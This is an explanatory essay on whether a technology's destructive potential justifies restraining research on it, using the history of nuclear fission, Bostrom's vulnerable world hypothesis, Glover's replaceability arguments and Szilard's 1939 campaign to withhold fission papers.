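# Should a Technology's Destructive Potential Limit Research on It? The Case of Nuclear Weapons

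## What is dual-use research, and what would it mean to restrain it?

Dual-use research is scientific work whose results can serve both peaceful purposes and military or otherwise harmful ones. Nuclear physics is the standard example. In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split the uranium atom. Less than seven years later the United States destroyed two Japanese cities with bombs based on that reaction, and in the 1950s engineers began using it to generate electricity. Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who first conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, told a colleague in 1935 that his ideas could cause an industrial revolution but might cause a disaster first, as the historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976).

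In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, the philosopher Thomas Douglas (2014) defines the dual-use quandary precisely. Someone is considering a project that will probably create or spread scientific knowledge. Others could use that knowledge in morally good and bad ways, and the risk of bad use is serious enough to make it unclear whether going ahead is permissible. Journal editors, funding agencies and governments can face this quandary, as well as scientists.

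This definition depends mainly on the seriousness of the risk, because almost everything has good and bad uses. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe surveyed 24 military technologies and concluded that nearly all technology, including ships and aircraft, is dual-use to some degree. The label therefore settles very little. In *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation* (2026), Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens argue that the term describes possible uses and cannot by itself support a moral verdict, which depends on who will use the technology, for what, and in what circumstances.

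Deciding whether to restrain research is hardest when the technology is also transformative, meaning that it changes the economy or the balance of power across whole societies. Holding back such a technology may mean giving up a great deal. Night-vision cameras are dual-use but not transformative. Nuclear fission altered relations between the great powers within a decade, and artificial intelligence may also be transformative because it has uses throughout the economy.

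Research restraint is a deliberate decision not to pursue, publish or test a line of research because of the harm it could enable. By this definition, a government that cancels a weapon because it costs too much is not exercising restraint, even if the decision makes the world safer. In practice, motives are mixed. *Paths Untaken* (Matthijs Maas, Verfassungsblog, 2022), a survey of technologies that people delayed or left unbuilt, includes the nuclear-powered aircraft, which governments dropped because of both risk and cost. Maas acknowledges that the exact reasons in such cases are often hard to separate.

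### Two meanings of "dual-use"

The EU's export-control law, *Dual-use Regulation 2021/821* (2021), defines dual-use items as those "which can be used for both civil and military purposes", including anything that could assist in making nuclear weapons. In *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* (the American export regulations), the US Bureau of Industry and Security groups terrorist uses with military ones. The EU's control list includes nuclear materials and equipment, lasers, computers and navigation systems, and anyone who exports a listed item from the EU needs a licence.

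Knowledge can count as an item, so emailing controlled technical data to someone outside the EU is an export, as is describing it over the telephone. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, the official summary of the regulation, lists researchers among possible exporters. Two exemptions protect ordinary science, one for information already in the public domain and the other for basic research "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". The EU (2025) repeats both in the nuclear technology section of its control list.

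Rules on pathogen research instead distinguish beneficial uses from harmful ones. Whether a use is military matters less here, because a terrorist or a careless laboratory can release a dangerous virus as easily as an army can. *Defusing the legal and ethical minefield of epigenetic applications in the military* reproduces a definition from the US National Academies, which apply the term to life-sciences research whose results "could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat with broad potential consequences".

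The first American rules of this type, from 2012 and 2014, covered 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment, according to the *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* from ASPR, the US health department's office for emergency preparedness. In July 2026 the government abandoned the list. Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), federal agencies may not fund work on any biological agent if the work has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility, and the consequences for society could be seriously harmful. The ban works through funding, and officials acknowledge in the policy that stopping all such research, including privately funded work, would take further legislation. Export controls remain in force, so an American biologist may have to deal with both meanings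 of "dual-use".

In 2011, research groups in the Netherlands and the United States showed, using ferrets, that H5N1 bird flu could pass through the air between mammals once it had acquired certain mutations. Charatsis compares the two governments' responses in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*. The US government asked an expert biosecurity board how great a threat publication would pose, while the Dutch government treated publication as an export. Dutch officials told Ron Fouchier, who led the Rotterdam group, that his manuscript contained controlled technology and required a licence. He applied under protest on 24 April 2012 and received the licence three days later.

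Fouchier then went to court, arguing that the work was basic research and that its methods had been in print for years. A district court sided with the government in 2013. An appeal court annulled that ruling in 2015, finding that Fouchier had suffered no damage because he had received his licence. This left open whether the work was basic research.

Under the Dutch approach, the ferret experiments needed no export licence; the state controlled the work only once the methods were about to go abroad. An assessment of benefit and harm can also apply to the experiment itself. In October 2014, for example, the US government halted federal funding for selected research that made pathogens more transmissible or deadly, before anyone had results to publish. Export law, however, covers centrifuges and guidance equipment, which pathogen rules do not.

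Whether a nuclear weapon counts as dual-use also depends on which of the two meanings is used. Douglas counts deterring war among the good uses that physicists could hope for. By that standard, even a weapon with no civil application has both a good use and a bad one, while export law treats it only as a weapon. The broad definition of dual-use technology covers both contrasts, since it includes any technology or knowledge that serves both peaceful ends and military or otherwise harmful ones.

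### Where restraint can apply

People can hold back at six points between an idea and an explosion, and the nuclear record has an example of each.

1. Choosing a research question: the founders of CERN, the European laboratory for nuclear and particle physics, wrote into its convention that it would have "no concern with work for military requirements", as SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, notes.
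2. Publishing: in 1940 Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, agreed to delay a paper predicting that uranium in a reactor would turn into a new element capable of fission, the one later named plutonium.
3. Building and testing: in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.
4. Deploying: the parties to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 undertook not to place nuclear weapons in orbit.
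5. Spreading to others: under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, five nuclear-armed states may not give such weapons to anyone, and all other parties renounce them.
6. Using: no government has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945.

In the strict sense, restraining research means limiting what scientists study, publish and test. Limits on deployment and use apply to weapons that already exist. Limits on the spread of nuclear technology and expertise fall between the two, because a state can acquire a finished bomb, a reactor or just a trained physicist.

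Restraint that succeeds at one point may fail at another, so anyone who claims that nuclear restraint worked or failed has to say at which point. Turner's paper stayed out of the journals, but the United States still built the plutonium bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. CERN avoided military work, but among its founding members, Britain tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1957 and France tested its first atomic bomb in 1960. During the long absence of nuclear war, countries built tens of thousands of warheads.

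The civil benefits lost also depend on the point at which restraint is applied. If physicists had refused in 1939 to study fission at all, they would have given up nuclear power and the medical isotopes that reactors produce, whereas a government that declines to drop a bomb gives up no civil benefit. Early restraint sacrifices more in this way but leaves less to control afterwards. A country that relies on restraint in use has to keep exercising it for as long as the weapons exist. For the life sciences, the World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) recommends building in measures against misuse throughout a project, rather than at a single point, and revising them when unexpected findings appear.

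### Why reactors and bombs have so much in common

An atom's nucleus consists of protons and neutrons. When a neutron strikes the nucleus of certain heavy atoms, the nucleus splits into two lighter ones. This process, called fission, releases tens of millions of times more energy per atom than burning coal. It also releases more neutrons, on average about two and a half for each uranium nucleus. If at least one of them splits another nucleus, the process sustains itself as a chain reaction. Reactor operators hold the reaction at a steady rate and draw off the heat, while in a bomb it multiplies through the material in a tiny fraction of a second.

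About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form, or isotope, that readily sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235. Fuel for most power reactors contains 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons typically use about 90 per cent. Enrichment is laborious because the two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so plants have to separate them using the very small difference in their weight. A plant that can make reactor fuel could in principle keep enriching uranium to weapons grade.

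Plutonium offers another route to a bomb. When uranium-238 in a reactor absorbs a neutron, it changes in steps into plutonium, which is fissionable like uranium-235. Every reactor running on ordinary uranium fuel therefore makes some plutonium, whatever its owners intend. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, chemists can separate the plutonium from the used fuel, a process called reprocessing. The separated plutonium can go into new reactor fuel or into a weapon. Uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb is called fissile material. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium-235, and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium.

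A country that builds up a full civil nuclear industry acquires much of what a bomb programme needs: enrichment or reprocessing plants, stocks of nuclear material, and people who know how to handle them. Vaynman and Volpe count nuclear technology among those whose military and civil uses outsiders find hard to tell apart. The overlap is incomplete, because a power reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb, and a state that wants a bomb must also design and assemble it, which generating electricity gives it no reason to do.

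Fusion is the reverse of fission. Very light nuclei, usually forms of hydrogen, join into heavier ones and release energy, as they do in the sun. This happens only at extreme temperatures, so a hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to supply the heat, and fusion then contributes much of the energy. The hydrogen bomb, which American scientists in 1949 called the "Super", can be hundreds of times more powerful than the bombs of 1945.

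In 1949 nobody knew of a civil use for the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb. Serious work on fusion power and proposals to dig harbours and canals with hydrogen bombs came in the 1950s. Some nuclear research, such as enrichment and reactor physics, is therefore dual-use, while some was purely military when governments had to decide whether to pursue it. Giving up the Super would not have deprived any country of a power station, so the decision of 1949 and 1950 is a different kind of test from the choice physicists faced in 1939.

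### Timeline

- December 1938: Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discover uranium fission in Berlin.
- June 1940: American physicists begin voluntary censorship of their own fission papers.
- July and August 1945: The United States tests an atomic bomb, then bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki.
- June 1946: The United States proposes international control of atomic energy at the United Nations.
- January 1950: President Truman orders work on the hydrogen bomb, against his scientific advisers' recommendation.
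- August 1963: The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sign the partial test ban.
- July 1968: The NPT opens for signature; it enters into force in March 1970.
- May 1974: India explodes a device containing plutonium from a reactor supplied for peaceful use.
- September 1996: A treaty banning all nuclear tests opens for signature; it has yet to enter into force.
- October 2006: North Korea, which had announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, tests a nuclear weapon.
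- February 2026: New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expires.

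## What is the argument for holding back dangerous research, and where can it fail?

The argument for research restraint weighs the harm that research could enable against the good it could do. It needs five premises:

1. The technology could cause catastrophic harm.
2. The research makes that harm likelier, or brings it nearer.
3. Holding back would lower the risk.
4. The benefits lost are smaller than the harm avoided, or people can get them another way.
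5. No milder measure would do as well.

If any one of these is false, the argument fails. Showing that a technology is terrifying establishes only the first.

Probably the best-known modern version is *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) by Bill Joy, a computer scientist and co-founder of Sun Microsystems. Joy warned about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules), whose products could copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Building nuclear weapons had required, at least for a time, rare materials and closely guarded information. Joy feared that the new technologies would require only knowledge, so a few people could do what had once taken a state. His remedy, "relinquishment", was to give up developing the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", which would restrict research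 across whole fields.

### Catastrophic harm

Before 1945, physicists had to judge the danger of nuclear weapons from theory, and eminent ones got it wrong. In September 1933 Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed the idea of extracting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". The remark annoyed Szilard into going for a walk, during which he thought of the chain reaction.

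In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom begins with this episode but imagines that nuclear weapons were easy to make. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of fissile material, which is hard to produce. In his scenario, anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

In this imagined history, Szilard sees that he must keep the discovery secret but has no good way to do so. Few colleagues will agree to stop publishing unless he explains the danger, and explaining it spreads the idea. If he persuades President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories, universities close their physics departments, and the dismissed physicists speculate about the secret until some of them work it out. Scientists abroad discover it independently. After the first cities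 burn, governments confiscate glass and batteries, pay informers and raid homes. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were a grey ball only because of a fact about physics that nobody knew in 1933, and the way to learn it was to do the research.

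Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball: if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic" condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. In the semi-anarchic condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing even the most widely condemned acts, and the world has no reliable way to solve global problems when vital security interests are at stake. Human motives also vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. If only one person in a million would use an easily made bomb, a world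 of eight billion people contains 8,000 such users.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Critics of this style of argument worry that a large enough imagined disaster can seem to justify any sacrifice. The philosopher Max More made this point against Joy in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). The institute promoted transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's Wager, in which belief in God is the best bet because it requires little sacrifice and may bring an infinite reward. He argued that Joy had skewed the comparison in the same way, by making relinquishment seem to require little sacrifice and be likely to succeed.

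The comparison would seriously weaken the argument if the chance of catastrophe were minute. An infinite reward makes any chance worth taking, but a finite disaster has to be reasonably likely before it can outweigh large benefits. Nobody can reliably measure that likelihood for a technology that does not yet exist. Joy cited one philosopher's estimate that the risk of human extinction was at least 30 per cent, but such figures are educated guesses. Joy's own forecasts have had mixed success. He thought a breakthrough to molecular "assemblers", machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, was quite likely within 20 years, but it had not happened by 2020. His expectation that intelligent machines would be possible by about 2030 has held up much better.

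Even careful calculations can be wrong. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Further calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test, in 1945, confirmed them. In 1954 American scientists predicted that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons. The scientists had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. Bostrom remarks that it was lucky the mistake was in this calculation and not in the one about the atmosphere.

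### What the research contributes

A scientist may accept that a technology is dangerous and still deny that research is to blame, because discovering something is different from using it. Douglas uses the term "scientific isolationism" for the view that scientists may choose their projects without morally assessing how others will use the results. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, came close to this view when he said that you go ahead when you see something "technically sweet", and argue about what to do with it after you have succeeded. The Nobel laureate Roger Guillemin distinguished science from technology and attributed the misuse of knowledge to politicians, engineers and technologists.

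Douglas answers by comparing science with other trades. Most people think a firm that sells household cleaning agents should consider whether buyers will make illegal drugs from them, even though the firm doesn't intend this. Scientific knowledge is also a tool with good and bad uses, so the burden of proof falls on scientists who want to be exempt from considering misuse.

John Forge, a philosopher of science, sets out a stricter standard in his chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013). He holds scientists responsible for the results they intend, those they foresee and some they should have foreseen. A physicist who studies reprocessing only to deal with nuclear waste is also responsible for its contribution to weapons, because the connection is well known. Forge does not blame Newton, who could not have foreseen every application of his theory of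 gravitation. In 1939 and 1940, however, physicists could see that publishing everything they knew about the uranium nucleus might well spur Germany and others to try harder to build a bomb.

Researchers on a large project can also argue that one person's share is too small to matter. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover addressed this excuse in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He imagines 100 armed bandits who enter a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch, and each bandit steals one villager's meal. A week later the bandits return, now with moral scruples. Each bowl holds 100 beans, and this time each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, yet the villagers lose their whole lunch again.

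Glover concludes that when harm builds up gradually, each contributor is responsible for a fraction of it, even if that fraction would be undetectable on its own. He calls this the principle of divisibility. It rebuts the excuse that a scientist's contribution is small, but does not address the claim that somebody else would have made the same contribution.

### Whether holding back lowers the risk

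According to the replaceability argument, refusing to do harmful work changes nothing because someone else will do it. Glover gives the example of a scientist offered a job in chemical weapons research. The scientist admits that his country would do better not to pursue the research, but points out that someone else will take the job if he turns it down. Glover observes that a hired killer or a concentration-camp guard could make the same excuse. Few people accept it from them, but anyone who judges actions by their consequences will find it hard to explain what is wrong with it.

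Glover rejects the objection "what if everyone did that?" A scientist who takes a weapons job can reply that the proper question is what would happen if everyone took such jobs whenever an equally qualified replacement was waiting, and that the same weapons would then exist. Acting as though others will follow can also be dangerous. A state that disarms because the world would be safer if all states disarmed may be the only one to do so, and may not survive. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes on Glover's essay, explains that he therefore accepts that an action is not wrong if it really makes no difference. The remaining question is how often refusal really makes no difference.

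Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000, and completing a piece of research creates a 10 per cent chance of it. The expected loss is then 100. Suppose also that a laboratory would give up a benefit of 20 by refusing the work. If nobody else would do the work, refusing is an easy choice, because the expected loss it avoids is greater than the benefit it gives up.

Now suppose that others will complete the work anyway with probability 0.9. Refusal prevents the work only one time in ten, so it avoids an expected loss of 10, which is not worth 20. If the probability is 0.7, refusal avoids 30 and is worth it. In general, with *q* for the probability that others finish, *p* for the chance of catastrophe, *L* for the loss and *B* for the benefit forgone, refusal pays when

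(1 − *q*) × *p* × *L* > *B*.

Here the two sides balance when *q*, the chance of replacement, is 0.8. A small difference either way changes the decision, and few people can estimate the chance that precisely. They may also tend to guess too high. Maas points out in his survey for Verfassungsblog that people remember dangerous weapons better than proposals that nobody built, and so underestimate how often restraint has happened.

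In this calculation, the laboratory loses the benefit of 20 whether or not someone else does the work. That is true of a salary, a prize or a country's head start, but the public can get a cure or cheap electricity from whoever finishes. If a replacement would supply the whole benefit, refusal loses it only when refusal also prevents the danger. At a *q* of 0.9, refusal then avoids an expected loss of 10 and gives up an expected benefit of 2. For such public benefits, the likelihood that someone else will do the work makes refusal less important but does not make it a mistake.

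The sum also omits the effect of delay. Suppose that a defence will arrive in ten years and that until then the technology, once it exists, carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. If refusal delays the technology by three years, it avoids an expected loss of about 30, even if others are certain to finish the work eventually. Bostrom argues more generally that the timing of a technology can matter even when its arrival is certain, because countermeasures may be ready if it arrives later.

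Refusal may also influence other people. A scientist who turns down weapons work on principle lowers its standing among colleagues, and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. He can also look for more useful research, which his replacement might never have considered doing. Glover emphasizes what he calls spirals, in which the number of people doing something affects how many others do it. When investors sell a currency, for example, confidence falls and more of them sell. Refusals could in principle spread in the same way, although Glover warns that it is often impossible to tell where a spiral will start. He also concedes that such effects may be too weak to settle the matter, as when an obscure scientist with little influence has a large family and no other prospect of work.

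Finally, it matters who develops the technology first. If the laboratory that refuses is careful and its rivals are not, the chance of catastrophe might be 15 per cent if the rivals succeed, instead of 10. With a 0.7 chance that they succeed, the expected loss after refusal is 105, compared with 100 if the careful laboratory had gone ahead. Refusal is then slightly worse, even before counting the lost 20. Many scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, reasoned like this about Nazi Germany, and one of them, Joseph Rotblat, resigned when he no longer believed Germany would build a bomb. Bostrom imagines that the project's leaders had calculated a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to be sure. He thinks they might still have tested the bomb, to reduce the chance that only Hitler would have it.

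Joy's critics relied heavily on this point. In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) predicted that abandoning broad areas of technology would drive the work underground, where only less responsible people, such as terrorists, would have the deadly expertise. Max More likened unilateral relinquishment to unilateral disarmament. He put the chance of a successful worldwide agreement at practically zero, noting that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons even though they are frightening and relatively easy to detect.

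Joy supports his case with the United States' decision to give up developing biological weapons without waiting for any other country to do so. He explains that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so American research would have armed rogue states and terrorists. The example is weaker evidence that others will follow than he suggests, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning these weapons and secretly kept making them. But it does expose a gap in the replaceability argument, which depends on rivals' chances of success being fixed. When a leading country's work makes the weapon easier for everyone else to build, stopping can lower the risk even if some rivals carry on.

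Some people would refuse to do dangerous research regardless of how its benefits and harms compared. Glover calls their rule the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's statement in his Nobel lecture that the lie may come into the world, and even dominate it, but not through him. Forge's *The Morality of weapons research* describes a related duty, though not an absolute one, to refrain from providing the means to harm. Glover admires people who live by the Solzhenitsyn principle but suspects that they may keep their own hands clean to the detriment of others. Although the principle gives an individual a reason to stay out of a project, it doesn't give a government any reason to think that staying out will make anyone safer.

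### The benefits lost

Restraint would sacrifice the least where research has few peaceful uses, but the fields that worried Joy had very large possible benefits. Kurzweil pointed to human insulin and better AIDS treatments, which biotechnology had already produced, and asked whether anyone would tell cancer patients that all bioengineered treatments were cancelled because someone might misuse the methods. He thought the good and bad results of technology were too entangled for anyone to keep one and discard the other. Progress in medicine, for example, depends on chemistry, physics and computing.

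Curiosity-driven research is also hard to assess because its benefits may be unknown when someone has to decide whether to allow it. Douglas quotes Marie Curie's reminder that when radium was discovered, nobody knew it would be useful in hospitals. An assessment made then would have left out the main benefit. It could equally have left out the main danger, so this uncertainty does not by itself favour going ahead.

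In his chapter for Rappert and Selgelid, Forge gives scientists two tiers of responsibility instead of asking them simply to add up benefits and harms. They must avoid research with harmful outcomes unless they have very good reasons for an exception, while research that prevents harm should be encouraged but is not a duty. He reasons that moral rules should be ones people can follow impartially, and a person can avoid harming anyone but cannot help everyone. Max More would find this unconvincing because he counts the deaths that a delayed treatment could have prevented as a harm of restraint. He argues that people overlook these deaths because they happen one at a time.

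The case for holding back research is stronger if a safer route offers the same benefit. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research*, an article about the life sciences, asks researchers to consider whether a different approach could achieve similar benefits with less risk. Bostrom gives the example of engineers' work on enriching uranium with lasers, which could make it possible to produce weapons material with less energy or in a smaller plant. Existing plants supply fuel for reactors, so the gain would be slightly cheaper electricity. Bostrom thinks this could hardly compensate for the added risk of proliferation, and that the world would probably be safer if enrichment became harder.

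Holding back research can also reduce scientists' freedom of inquiry. *The dual use of research ethics committees* reports that writers on dangerous biology often describe the whole debate as a conflict between this freedom and the duty to avoid causing harm. The political claim that the state should leave scientists free to choose their own aims is easily confused with the moral claim that scientists may ignore the likely uses of their work. Douglas separates the two and shows that the political claim does not help a physicist who is legally free to publish decide whether to do so. A person can oppose censorship and still think that a colleague should withhold a paper.

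The philosopher Philip Kitcher disputes that free inquiry is an absolute right. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), he follows John Stuart Mill in tracing its value to a more basic freedom, people's freedom to work out and pursue their own idea of a good life. Research likely to damage this freedom for others therefore cannot be defended by appealing to it. Kitcher's example is research into whether disadvantaged groups are naturally less able, in a society too ready to believe that they are. He concludes that scientists may have a moral duty not to pursue such questions, but he opposes a legal ban because he expects it would make the prejudice worse. His reasoning seems to apply more strongly to research that could kill people, because death takes this freedom away entirely. Whether a ban on that research would backfire is a separate question that depends on the facts.

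### Milder measures

Kurzweil agreed with Joy that a responsible answer to the danger included giving up some research, but disagreed about how much. He favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, under which engineers would not build devices able to replicate in a natural environment. Another safeguard would store the instructions for replication on a secure central server, so that a device could not copy itself without permission. Miller and Selgelid (2008), in *Ethical and philosophical consideration of the dual-use dilemma in the biological sciences*, likewise ask scientists to avoid some projects when the potential for harmful misuse is great, without calling for a whole field to be closed.

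For the dangers that remained, Kurzweil looked to regulation, police surveillance and technical defences. He was encouraged by the example of computer viruses. People had feared that viruses would destroy the networks in which they spread, but defences developed in response, and he put the damage at much less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the benefit of computers. He answered the objection that computer viruses do not kill by saying that society would respond far more intensely to something that did. But programmers improved antivirus software by learning from thousands of attacks that did limited harm, and nobody could learn in this way from a weapon whose first use killed millions.

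Joy doubted that defences would work. He cited the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who had been privy to discussions of President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles and called the idea of protecting the whole country this way nonsense. A proposed shield against runaway nanotechnology might itself attack the living world, much as an immune system can turn on the body. Joy concluded that developing such shields would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to guard against.

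A less sweeping answer is to work on protection first. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the risks from other technologies. The principle applies even if a dangerous invention cannot be prevented forever, because the aim is only to have the defence first or, failing that, soon afterwards. His examples of technologies to speed up include better monitoring of disease outbreaks and ways of detecting secret weapons programmes.

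This works less well for nuclear weapons. Bostrom allows that an adequate defence against them may be impossible, and the principle offers no lasting solution where destruction stays easier than protection. Defensive work is also hard to separate from offensive work, and Forge denies that any weapon is inherently defensive. A method of tracking submarines, for example, might encourage a nuclear attack even if it seemed to protect the country that owned it. Many strategists believe that submarines carrying nuclear missiles helped keep the Cold War stable, because neither side could hope to destroy them all in a surprise attack. If one side could find them, it might be tempted to strike first, and the other side, knowing this, might be tempted to strike sooner.

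Surveillance would restrain the public instead of limiting research. For a world in which anybody could destroy a city, Bostrom describes a system in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, while software watches for suspicious activity and alerts officials. He does not recommend this for the world as it is. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that critics often overlook this condition, and quotes Bostrom's statement that the reason for such measures is about as strong as his hypothesis is probable. Still, the example shows that a policy that spares research may be much harsher than one that restricts it.

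Restraint itself requires some monitoring, because each party must be able to check that the others have stopped. Joy expected this to mean a loss of privacy and commercial secrecy, and he wanted scientists to take an ethical oath and report violations. He thought verification becomes harder as forbidden work becomes more difficult to distinguish from legitimate work. In his view, the physicists of 1945 had an easier task, because atomic tests left measurable radioactivity and nuclear technology separated "reasonably" into commercial and military uses. He was right about the radioactivity, but the two uses were less separate than he supposed, because enrichment and reprocessing serve both.

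## Could physicists have held back the atomic bomb?

Physicists tried twice to keep their work on fission from helping Nazi Germany build a bomb. The first attempt, in the spring of 1939, collapsed within weeks. The second, in 1940, kept American fission research out of the journals for the rest of the war. Both aimed to limit publication, not the research itself. Leo Szilard, who started the campaign, wanted physicists in friendly countries to keep experimenting and share their results privately.

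### The secret patent

Szilard first tried to control the chain reaction by patenting it. He applied in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, warning officials of explosives "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs", as Weart recounts. A secret patent could not have stopped German scientists from having the same idea. In Katja Grace's 2014 *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, suggests that Szilard mainly wanted British officials to take an interest and pay for experiments, which they did not do.

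In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists agree to share results in the "dangerous zone" only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic because they found scientific secrecy alien, suspected that he wanted to make money from his patent, and thought his chain reaction would not work. They were right that the mechanisms he then had in mind would not work. Nobody had yet discovered fission, and Szilard was looking for some other process in which one neutron would release two.

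He predicted that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". By December 1938, however, he had lost faith in the idea. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalls writing to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. A few weeks later he heard about fission and cancelled the withdrawal by telegram.

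### The attempt of 1939

Szilard learned of the discovery in January 1939 from Eugene Wigner, a fellow Hungarian physicist at Princeton. He saw at once that fission might make his chain reaction possible. He thought the people most likely to have the same idea were Enrico Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University from Fascist Italy, and Frédéric Joliot in Paris. Before he could speak to Fermi, he caught a cold that kept him in bed for a week or more. Meanwhile, Fermi discussed the possibility of a chain reaction at a private meeting in Washington.

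Szilard asked another Columbia physicist, Isidor Rabi, to tell Fermi that they should keep such ideas secret. Fermi replied "Nuts!" He explained that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi said that 10 per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst.

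On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot that a chain reaction might lead to bombs "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments". The letter was tentative. Szilard explained that physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publishing but had not reached a conclusion, and that he might send a cable later. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning that he was studying fission but not that anyone wanted to keep it secret. The French had good reason to expect that Fermi would publish first if they waited. When weeks passed without a cable, they assumed that Szilard had given up.

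Szilard had no job and no laboratory. He borrowed $2,000 from a friend, rented a gram of radium for a neutron source, and joined Walter Zinn, who had suitable equipment at Columbia. On 3 March, in a single afternoon, they found that fission released neutrons, and Fermi's group confirmed it with a different experiment. German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia on 15 March. The next day both groups sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal.

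A few days later Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller, urged Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi regarded publication as basic to scientific morality, but he accepted that the majority was against him and agreed to have the journal delay printing. Then they learned that Joliot's team had already announced the discovery in *Nature*.

Fermi now thought there was nothing left to hide. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission released, and a chain reaction would die out if the number was too low. He also expected Joliot to change his mind, since the Americans could read French results while the French could not read American ones. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department.

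While Pegram deliberated, Szilard's friends recruited other laboratories. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, cabled the French with a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but editors would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts.

The prominent British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promptly agreed to support the plan, and its organisers expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion or that anyone could hide important results from military experts, but he went along. A group in Washington promised to withhold its future papers. The editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all important American physics papers, also joined.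 The organisers now mainly needed the French to agree.

Joliot and his colleagues cabled that the proposal to withhold publication was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had reported in February that the Washington group had seen neutrons from fission. Szilard answered that those neutrons were harmless, since they emerged seconds after fission and were too few to sustain a chain reaction. Joliot finally replied, "Question studied my opinion is to publish now".

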